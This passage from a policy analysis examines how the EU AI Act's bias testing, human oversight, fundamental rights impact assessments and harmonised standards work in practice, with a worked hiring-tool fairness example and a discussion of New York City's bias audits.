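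When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, it replaced the exception for bias testing with a broader one, Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. Deployers and the providers of other AI systems may now do so too, though the article does not oblige them to look for bias.

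The safeguards in Article 4a could obstruct outside assessors. The provider must not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. On a literal reading, an independent assessor could not repeat the most important bias test. A provider might argue that an assessor working under contract on the provider's own computers is not another party, and Annex VII does give notified bodies full access to relevant data sets. The Commission should settle this before certification begins.

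Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

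An assessor can easily check that an override button exists, but finding out whether staff use it properly is much harder. An organisation that builds and uses a system for assessing social insurance claims told FRA that a person formally makes each decision, but that perhaps "one just presses the button and accepts" the AI's suggestion. An assessor could count how often staff depart from the suggestions, but a low number might mean either that staff are careless or that the suggestions are good. Including some deliberately wrong suggestions in a training exercise would help to distinguish these explanations.

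*Article 27* of the European Union's AI Act separately requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use an Annex III high-risk system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if those harms occur. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, and a summary goes into a public database, except in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

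Proportionality is missing from this list. An impact assessment under the GDPR must explicitly address whether the processing of personal data is necessary and proportionate. Article 27 covers risks and countermeasures but not whether the deployer should use the system at all, and it doesn't specify any result that would stop the deployment. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form that combines the two assessments, has a heading for necessity and proportionality in its data protection part.

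Since the 2026 amendment, deployers may copy relevant parts of their data protection assessment into the rights assessment, or refer to them. This avoids duplicate work and may indirectly bring in the question of proportionality. It could also encourage a deployer to copy its privacy analysis and give little thought to other rights. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Spanish consumer federation, had already criticised the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

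### A hiring tool with equal error rates

An example shows why a number cannot replace the legal test. An employer uses AI to screen 1,000 men, 500 of whom are qualified for the job, and 1,000 women, 300 of whom are qualified. The tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

So the tool selects 450 men, of whom 400 are qualified and 50 are not, and 310 women, of whom 240 are qualified and 70 are not. The women's selection rate is 0.69 of the men's. American agencies adopted a guideline in 1978 that treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination, and New York City's bias audits report the same kind of ratio. By this measure the tool looks unfair to women, but an engineer could reply that it makes mistakes at the same rate for both sexes.

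An employer may care most about a third measure, the share of selected applicants who are qualified, which is 89% for men and 77% for women. A manager who noticed this gap might start to trust the tool's female candidates less, even though the tool treated qualified women the same as qualified men.

The tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. If a proportion *q* of a group is qualified, the proportion of qualified people among those selected is 0.8*q* ÷ (0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)). This is 89% when *q* is 0.5 and 77% when *q* is 0.3. As long as the error rates are equal and the tool selects some unqualified people, this figure can be the same for both groups only if they contain the same proportion of qualified applicants.

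Adjusting the tool to satisfy one measure makes another worse. The next table keeps the men's results fixed and changes only which women pass.

| | Selected | Ratio to men | Qualified who pass | Unqualified who pass | Selected who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, for comparison | 450 | – | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Women, original tool | 310 | 0.69 | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Women, with 50 more qualified women | 360 | 0.80 | 97% | 10% | 81% |
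| Women, with 50 more unqualified women | 360 | 0.80 | 80% | 17% | 67% |
| Women, with 40 fewer unqualified women | 270 | 0.60 | 80% | 4% | 89% |

Both ways of reaching a four-fifths ratio give men and women different error rates. In the last row, selected women are as likely to be qualified as selected men, but the ratio is lower and the error rates are unequal. Greater accuracy would not remove the conflict. A perfect tool would select all 500 qualified men, all 300 qualified women and nobody else, so its ratio would be 0.60, lower than the original tool's.

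EU law would not settle which of these measures to use, and it has no four-fifths rule. Indirect sex discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In the *Seymour-Smith* case of 1999, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British condition for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court of Justice thought this gap did not look large enough on its face, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. Here the tool passes 45% of men and 31% of women, so a court would probably find a disadvantage and ask the employer to justify it.

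Finding qualified staff is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't explain why only 300 women count as qualified. Suppose the employer's definition requires five years of unbroken employment, and 200 of the women it excludes could do the job but took time off to raise children. Then 500 women are actually qualified. The tool passes 240 of the original 300 and only 20 of the other 200, so a capable woman has a 52% chance of passing, while a capable man still has an 80% chance. The error rates were equal only because the employer's definition counted these 200 women as unqualified.

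If the employer dropped the condition and the tool then treated all 500 women as it treats qualified men, it would select 450 women and the ratio would be 1. Whether the employer must drop the condition depends on the job. Recent, continuous practice may matter for a surgeon, but it is hard to see why a shop assistant would need it. A court would need evidence about the work and about other ways of choosing people for it, and the tool's test results contain neither.

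Setting a lower bar for women would raise a different legal problem, because treating applicants differently by sex is normally direct discrimination. EU law allows some positive action. In 2000 the Court of Justice accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where women were under-represented. That year it also rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better qualified rivals. The law might therefore treat the two ways of adding 50 women quite differently, though both produce a ratio of exactly 0.80.

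The ratio also depends on who applies. At an employer whose male and female applicants were equally qualified, the same tool would select both at the same rate. So the provider cannot know the ratio before it sells the tool, and a certificate stating one would provide little assurance.

The AI Act leaves hiring tools to self-assessment, so nobody outside the companies involved has to examine any of this. A city council that used this tool would have to assess its impact on fundamental rights, but an ordinary private employer, such as a supermarket chain, would not, even if it used the tool on far more people.

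### What providers and deployers do today

For its study, FRA conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts between the summer of 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eighteen members of the public also took part in focus groups and interviews.

None of the providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. More of them considered discrimination than in FRA's earlier study from 2020, but this did not always lead to action. One deployer in employment had measured bias by gender and age but took no new steps as a result.

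Interviewees tended to miss the rights closest to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. A company whose software detects asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later indicated that the software's output might influence the asylum decision. An expert explained that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, the authorities will presume that the applicant is lying.

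Some of the problems were practical. One system assesses children's reading by tracking their eye movements, which works badly for children with dyslexia or poor sight. Another deployer in education told parents in a letter that the AI's analyses were "completely objective", and there was no formal way to complain about the results.

Many interviewees relied on human oversight to prevent harm. FRA warns that oversight cannot be the only safeguard, since the overseers may also be biased or may defer to the machine. In a press release, FRA (2025) described approaches to reducing risk as fragmented and unproven. An assessor can therefore confirm that a provider took a recommended measure, but has little evidence that the measure protects anyone.

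Interviewees also disagreed about which systems are high-risk, sometimes even about the same system. The exemption for minor tasks in Article 6(3) adds to the problem. FRA points out that a dialect test might count as mere preparation for an asylum decision and still ruin an applicant's case.

The study is small, and most of the Act's duties did not yet apply when FRA did the interviews, so it doesn't show how common these failings are or whether they have continued. An engineer who forgets to mention a right in an interview may have colleagues who deal with it. But FRA spoke to people who were already building and using such systems, and in 38 interviews it found no provider or deployer with a structured approach, so it would be surprising if such approaches were common elsewhere.

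FRA recommends that authorities interpret the definition of AI broadly and the Article 6(3) exemption narrowly, and monitor how providers use the exemption. It wants guidance on impact assessments to always cover privacy, equality and access to a remedy, and to give practical examples of the other rights at stake in each field. It also says that simplifying the rules must not lower existing protection. It wants the EU and its member states to fund research into which safeguards work, especially bias testing. They should also fund independent bodies with expertise in fundamental rights, because FRA believes that self-assessment works properly only under their supervision.

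### Guidance and the new template

The Commission has begun to provide some of this guidance. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain with examples which systems the main duties cover. According to law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission's draft interprets the exemption narrowly, as FRA had wanted. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected the final version by the end of 2026.

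These guidelines help a provider determine whether it must manage risks to fundamental rights, but not how much risk it may accept. In the draft, the European Commission (2026) promised further guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves. It also said that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court can do so only when a case reaches it, which may be years after the duties begin.

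The template for the impact assessment is also still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced it on 16 November 2026. The AI Office developed the draft with advice from FRA and invited deployers to try it on one of their own systems. Anyone may comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version from 2 December 2027, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

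The template turns the list in Article 27 into questions. This should make the assessments easier to compare, and a small town without a human rights lawyer will at least know what to consider. But a questionnaire also makes it easy to give the same bland answers about every system. The tests with deployers would be more informative if the AI Office gave two teams the same system and compared their answers. If one team found a serious risk to the right to education and the other found none, the questions would need more work.

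Several organisations have produced their own methods. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* takes public authorities through the process in five phases. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) sets out a method for EU-funded research projects, which is aligned with the AI Act but is not official guidance. Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) reports that this method rates likelihood and severity for each right on a four-level scale, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Rijo's *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026) describes free software from Catalonia's data protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each affected right.

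Refusing to average is sensible. If a benefits system had a low impact on four rights, scored 1 each, and a very high impact on the right to social assistance, scored 4, the average would be 1.6, which looks harmless. Even without averaging, a rating is only a summary of an assessor's judgement. Two assessors could agree on every fact about a system and still rate the severity of its impact differently, so their written reasons are more useful to a regulator than the rating.

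### Can product-safety assessors judge rights?

Critics of the Act argue that product-safety procedures, and the companies that carry them out, are unsuited to judging conformity with fundamental rights. Some premises of this argument are stronger than others.

One good objection to treating rights as just another hazard in Article 9 is that a right protects each person separately, so a benefit to many people doesn't by itself excuse a wrong to one. A safety engineer, by contrast, adds up expected injuries and compares the total with a tolerable level. But the objection exaggerates the difference, because proportionality also involves weighing, and courts do look at error rates. In the passenger case, the Court of Justice had to explain why the burden on travellers was justified and which safeguards made it so. A provider that had to give such an explanation in its risk file would come much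 closer to doing what the Charter requires.

Another premise is that certification comes too early. A notified body examines a system before sale, but proportionality depends on what customers do with it later, as the varying ratio of the hiring tool illustrates. The Act addresses this by having the provider consider the uses it can foresee and the deployer assess its own. This division would work if every deployer with power over people's lives had to make an assessment, but it fails for private employers because they do not have to.

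Critics also doubt that certifiers are competent to judge rights. The legislators evidently shared this doubt, since they cited certifiers' background in product safety as a reason to limit outside assessment. The reply is that the skill can be learned, because people who are not judges already apply tests of this kind. Data protection authorities do so regularly, and companies have had to consider proportionality in their GDPR impact assessments since 2018. Notified bodies must also employ legal as well as technical specialists.

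Non-judges can apply the test, but it does not follow that a company's contractor should make the final decision. The Swedish regulator had a legal mandate and took no fee from the school, and the municipality could appeal to a court. A notified body is usually its client's contractor, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for this arrangement.

Defenders of the Act can also point out that many of its duties concern process, which assessors are good at checking. Assessors can establish whether a provider looked for bias, recorded what it found and tested the override function. Given what FRA found, this alone would be progress. But checking process has the same limit as the Illinois audit, because a provider could follow every step and still accept a risk that no court would tolerate. An assessor should be able to report that the provider's reasons for accepting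 a risk are missing or don't follow from its own evidence, even without the power to declare the system illegal.

The people whose rights are at stake have no part in the procedure. The provider and the assessor negotiate over a file that the job applicant or asylum seeker never sees. Consultation could partly correct this. When FRA discussed AI reading tests with six parents, some raised the problem of children who stutter or speak a dialect, which a developer should hear about before release. A recital in the Act suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 does not require it. Making consultation compulsory would cost little compared with the rest of the assessment. Organisations may choose representatives who are likely to agree with them, so they should have to publish whom they consulted and which objections they rejected.

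The argument is weakest where a violation of rights is also a measurable physical harm. If software for detecting skin cancer misses more tumours on dark skin, it is both unsafe and discriminatory, and an assessor of medical devices is well placed to discover this. The argument is strongest for systems such as the hiring tool, where the dispute is about what counts as fair.

Yet the Act leaves the assessment of those systems to their providers. A software company has no more authority over fundamental rights than a certification company, usually knows no more about them, and has a much larger stake in the answer. Anyone who accepts the whole argument against certifiers should object even more to self-assessment.

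### Who should decide?

Engineers now make many of these decisions by default. An engineer setting the pass threshold for applicants may choose equal error rates because they are easy to measure, without realising that this settles a question about fairness. Engineers should measure the effects of each option, including those they would reject, but their employer should not leave the choice to them.

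A lawyer can explain which differences in treatment need a justification and whether the proposed justification resembles any that courts have accepted. But a lawyer who works for the company may concentrate on making the file easy to defend. Lawyers also need engineers to tell them which alternatives exist, because it is hard to argue that a condition is necessary if nobody has tested the tool without it.

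Courts have the final say, and they are the only ones on this list who must hear both sides and give public reasons, but they act late. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official databases to flag possible welfare fraud, because the 2014 law behind it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

Many victims never go to court because they don't know that a system treated them unfairly. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence against it. A woman rejected by the hiring tool would see only her own result and couldn't know that the tool had passed 45% of the men and 31% of the women.

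Regulators are better placed to deal with recurring problems. They can compare many systems, act before anyone sues, and consult the public about trade-offs that affect everyone. FRA lists some of their powers under the Act. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can include equality bodies, can demand the documents they need and in some cases ask for technical tests. Data protection authorities supervise high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice. But some of these authorities already struggle to find the resources for their work, and a regulator that receives thousands of impact assessments may have time to read only a few.

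The most sensible division of labor is for regulators to set general expectations for each kind of use, subject to court review, and for outside assessors to check the facts. An assessor could report that the hiring tool selected women at 0.69 times the rate for men, that the employer's definition of "qualified" excluded 200 capable women because of career breaks, and that the employer had not tried the tool without that condition. These findings would be very useful to a regulator or a rejected applicant, and the assessor would not have to make a legal judgment.

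A regulator could also decide in advance which findings call for an explanation. For example, it could require any employer with a selection ratio below 0.8 to justify the difference and show which alternatives it had tested. Employers would soon aim for ratios just above 0.8, so the regulator should also inspect some employers above the threshold and make clear that reaching it does not protect them from a discrimination claim.

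## Can technical standards give assessors the criteria they lack?

Technical standards can give assessors precise criteria for matters such as record-keeping and cybersecurity, but someone must make a value judgement before a standard can set how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. The EU has asked private standards bodies to write criteria for the AI Act, but by early December 2026 only a standard on quality management appears to have gained legal effect. The United States has no comparable process, so auditors in Illinois will mostly assess the largest developers against criteria those developers wrote.

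### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated general requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run, and a standard can specify which events.

The Commission starts the process with a formal request. For AI, it sent the first request in May 2023, before the Act was law, to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. It replaced that request in 2025 to match the final text. JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that the two organisations set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. The Commission put the number of these officials at seven in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who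 investigates complaints about EU institutions.

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. Their members then vote on the final text. The Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A published standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

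In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC introduced a shortcut for AI standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but if a critic finds a real flaw, companies may still apply the flawed text until a second edition appears. The first AI Act standard seems to have gone to a vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* lists voting as closed on 11 June 2026.

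### What the presumption of conformity does

Manufacturers who rely on cited standards are presumed to comply with the law unless a regulator proves that a particular system breaks it. The Commission slightly overstated this when it told the Ombudsman that they are "automatically deemed compliant". A provider that uses its own method has to explain why the method satisfies the Act's general wording, which costs more and may not convince anyone. Most companies therefore follow the standard, though it is formally voluntary.

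A technical standard narrows the question an assessor has to answer. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Without a standard, a notified body examining a face-recognition system has to argue about what is appropriate with the provider, who is also its client. If a standard lists the attacks to test and the evidence to keep, two notified bodies are more likely to reach the same result, and the provider can't easily accuse either of inventing requirements. A lenient body would have to ignore a written clause, and its notifying authority could later discover that it had.

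The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, and EN 18286, the quality management standard, deals with how a provider organises its work. A company could follow every clause and still sell a system that often misidentifies people. EN 18286 alone also does not let a biometrics provider do without a notified body, because that option depends on standards for the system itself on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

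A standard can also make an assessor less likely to look for problems it doesn't cover. If someone later invents an attack that the cybersecurity standard doesn't address, a vulnerable system can keep its presumption of conformity until a regulator intervenes or the committee revises the standard.

### One standard cited, the others late

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first standard to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. Three other important texts are still drafts, marked "prEN". Their dates come from one of the drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for the other two, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

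| Standard | Subject | Public enquiry began | Publication | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 30 October 2025 | July 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | May 2026 | Still a draft | None yet |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | Planned for January 2027 | None yet |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 28 May 2026 | Planned for May 2027 | None yet |

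The table does not show all of JTC 21's work. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents and 35 in preparation. The published ones include background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, neither of which helps a provider show that its system meets the Act.

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by August 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter, a year before the duties for sensitive uses were due to begin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties to December 2027. In recital 2, legislators wrote that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. The duties might therefore have been postponed even if the standards had been on time.

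The new date may also be tight. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and its citation also takes three months, providers will have about three months to apply it before 2 December. *Making digital regulation work*, an article about interviews with 23 European AI providers, estimates that implementing a single standard realistically takes 6 to 12 months. Providers have an interest in asking for more time, but even half the lower estimate would take up all three months.

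The catalogue dates may be too pessimistic, though. An earlier entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, listed January 2027 as the planned publication date for the quality management standard, which came out six months sooner. If the logging standard moves from enquiry to citation as fast as EN 18286 did, the Commission will cite it in May 2027, leaving more than six months. Companies can also start work from the drafts, though they may have to redo some of it.

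### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

Many companies already advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Accepting the standard under the Act would have saved JTC 21 a lot of work. The Commission considered this but rejected it for quality management, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

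In ISO's management standards, risk broadly means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 30 creditworthy people a year, and the lender loses €200 in profit on each. The total loss of €6,000 is probably less than the cost of fixing the model, so a lender considering only its own objectives might reasonably leave the fault alone. The Act requires it to consider what happens to the 30 people.

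ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, so a certified lender would have to consider them. But it lets the organisation decide what level of risk to accept and which controls to use. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that a company has a working management system, but weak evidence that the system protects the people the Act is meant to protect.

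Certified companies do not need to start again. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British edition, maps the Act's obligations to their existing management system. BSI has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells both this standard and the management system standard, but the advice is plausible because both standards have requirements such as assigned responsibilities and document control.

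### The Commission's fallback

If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself. One ground is that the standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. A provider that follows the common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as it would under the standards, and one that doesn't must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Commission guidance has neither effect.

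In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards deficient. There are sensible reasons for this. Few people can write such rules, many of them already sit on JTC 21, and companies might stop contributing to a standard they expect the Commission to replace.

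But a fallback begun only after a finished standard has failed would probably come too late. If the Commission rejected the logging standard in September 2027, it would have three months to write a replacement, consult on it and get it through a committee of member states. The Commission could prepare drafts now for the few subjects on which the Act most depends, especially risk management, and discard them if JTC 21 delivers adequate standards.

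### Should private committees decide questions about rights?

The main objection to this system is that elected legislators wrote the general duties, but private bodies are deciding what those duties mean in practice. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius analysed the Commission's draft and concluded that standardisation was "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur". Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) quote them and update the argument in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*. Large international companies can afford to send experts to years of technical meetings, whereas civil society groups are few and often only observe. Under the Act, participants "shall seek" a balanced representation of interests, but they are not obliged to achieve it.

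Two of the paper's nine writers work for a TÜV company, and the paper's first recommendation is mandatory third-party audits, which TÜV companies sell. That matters little for its point about standards, since standards can reduce the demand for outside assessors. PYMNTS's *Governing AI Through Standards* (2025), which summarizes a legal article, describes similar worries about participation and transparency.

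Suppose an exam-marking system makes more mistakes with pupils who learned the language late. JTC 21 could set a limit, for instance that no group's error rate may exceed the average by more than two percentage points, and an assessor could check this in a day. But a committee of engineers and consultants would then have decided how much worse a school may treat these pupils than others.

Alternatively, the standard could require the provider to measure the gap, consult teachers and pupils, try to reduce the gap, and record who accepted what remained and why. Defenders of standards have this kind of clause in mind when they reply that a standard can prescribe a process without fixing the outcome. They are right, but an assessor who confirms that the provider followed the steps still has no criterion for saying that a gap of ten points is too large. A standard therefore helps less with the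 hardest judgements the more it respects the limits of the committee's authority.

The Commission's checklist makes the reply harder to use. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. These rules suit physical products such as fire doors, but for the exam system they favour the numerical limit, which, like the hiring tool's selection ratio, is better left to a public authority. Standards could fix how providers measure the gap, which is JTC 21's area of expertise, and the Commission could set the limit in common specifications, on which member states would vote.

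### Who sits on the committee?

The evidence on industry dominance is poor, partly because the committee is secretive. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission answered by citing a questionnaire from JTC 21's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

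Neither side can prove its case to outsiders. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and counting the experts doesn't show who writes the text. The Commission has no official statistics of its own. The committee's online platform names only the national body that appointed each expert, and CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

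Civil society has some influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. Small firms are a counterweight to the largest companies, but some also sell AI, and their interests can differ from those of a rejected job applicant.

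Money is the more obvious constraint. The EU pays these three organisations and an environmental coalition a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all standards, including those for toys and machinery. JTC 21 alone is preparing 35 documents. A company that sells AI can treat a full-time expert on the committee as a business expense, but a consumer group has to take that expert away from other work.

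The complainant wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, including those on conflicts of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. That is a fair argument against banning such experts, but not against publishing each expert's employer and main clients, which would exclude nobody.

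*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November by the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission. Anjinho accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether private committees should be writing the standards.

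### What the Commission and the courts can correct

The Commission's power to refuse citation is a real safeguard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, which shows that it will turn down a convenient text. But it cannot rewrite a standard's technical content. With a deadline approaching, it may have to choose between a mediocre standard and none, and companies would press it to accept the mediocre one.

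In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard was part of EU law and that the Court could therefore interpret it. An Irish builder had sued the supplier of stone fill that damaged a building, and the dispute depended partly on the standard for such material. The Court also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies do their work. If a harmonised AI standard is ambiguous, the Court could decide what it means, rather than leaving that to companies and their assessors.

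*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) arose after two nonprofits asked the Commission for free copies of toy safety standards, which standards bodies normally sell. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they have legal effects. On this reasoning, anyone should be able to obtain EN 18286 for free now that the Commission has cited it, including a parent who wants to know what an exam-marking company had to do.

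The Commission argues that the ruling does not extend to drafts, minutes or lists of participants, which have no legal effect. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether it does. The public can therefore demand to read a finished rule but currently has no clear right to learn who wrote it or which alternatives the committee rejected.

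Court review also has limits. Berendt and colleagues cite the lawyers Martin Ebers and Chiara Streitbörger, who object that the Court does not check whether a harmonised standard is itself valid. Someone could presumably challenge the Commission's decision to cite the standard, because that decision is an official act, but they would first have to trace the harm to a clause in a technical document. Court review is a good way to correct a badly written clause, but it is a poor substitute for broad participation in writing it.

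### When the company writes the criteria

American auditors will have no equivalent of JTC 21's standards, and under Illinois's SB 315 they will mostly apply the developer's own safety framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, but it does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so two developers could follow it faithfully and accept very different levels of risk.

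Europe is not far ahead on frontier models. The Commission's current request for standards from CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, and developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models define their own criteria for acceptable risk. This approach has an advantage while the science is so unsettled, because a developer can revise its framework within weeks of discovering a new danger, whereas EN 18286 took almost a year to get from public enquiry to citation.

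When a client supplies the criteria, ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, requires the auditor to decide first whether they are suitable. Among other things, they must be complete, neutral and reliable enough for different auditors to apply consistently. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would have difficulty meeting this test. Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and American standards contain a similar test. An auditor could therefore argue that it must assess the wording of a developer's framework before checking compliance. The developer could reply that the legislature has already chosen the criteria. The first audits under the act will probably have to settle this.

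Suppose a framework contains 60 commitments. The auditor finds that the company kept 40 and broke 5, and that the other 15 are too vague to test. The company could announce that it had kept 40 of its 45 testable commitments, or 89%. If it then rewrote the five broken commitments in vaguer language, its score the next year would be 40 out of 40, though its conduct had not improved. An auditor can expose this by listing the untestable commitments and reporting how their number has changed.

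The auditor can treat thresholds the same way. A company might require extra safeguards once a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, then raise the threshold to 50% shortly before releasing a model that solves 35% without those safeguards in place. The release would comply with the new framework but would have broken the old one. The auditor can report both facts without judging which threshold is right. It can also compare the framework with those of other developers, which are public. Readers would then learn whether the company had passed a demanding test or an easy one it had designed for itself.

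Such comparisons would be easier if developers used common criteria, and the White House accord commits six of them to developing standards together. But the accord does not require a public enquiry, and no authority can reject the resulting standards. The six companies have promised weaker safeguards than the European ones, which critics already consider too weak.

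## Did earlier audit mandates change what companies did?

Earlier audit mandates changed some companies' behaviour, but less than their supporters hoped. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, yet most of the employers that researchers checked had published no audit, and outsiders could not tell which of them were required to. The EU's audits of the largest online platforms, first published in late 2024, covered nearly every company they were meant to cover and found many breaches. But where a platform's duties were vague, the auditors mostly checked its paperwork.

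### How New York's bias audits work

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers and employment agencies may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor groups applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members the tool selected. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The American four-fifths guideline applies to this ratio.

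When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for the whole sample. This count can mislead if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate, but the audit doesn't show this.

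Missing data can also hide a gap. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and 5 of 50 people who did not state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9, but if those 50 people were all women, the true ratio would be 0.67. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that accounting for missing data could often bring the audited tools' ratios below four-fifths.

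The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment pages of its website. It must tell candidates that it uses the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. It does not have to fix or stop using a tool with a poor ratio. The theory was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then demand better ones from vendors.

The auditor must be an outside expert with no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but needs no licence or accreditation. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to work out how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

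### Employers decide whether the law covers them

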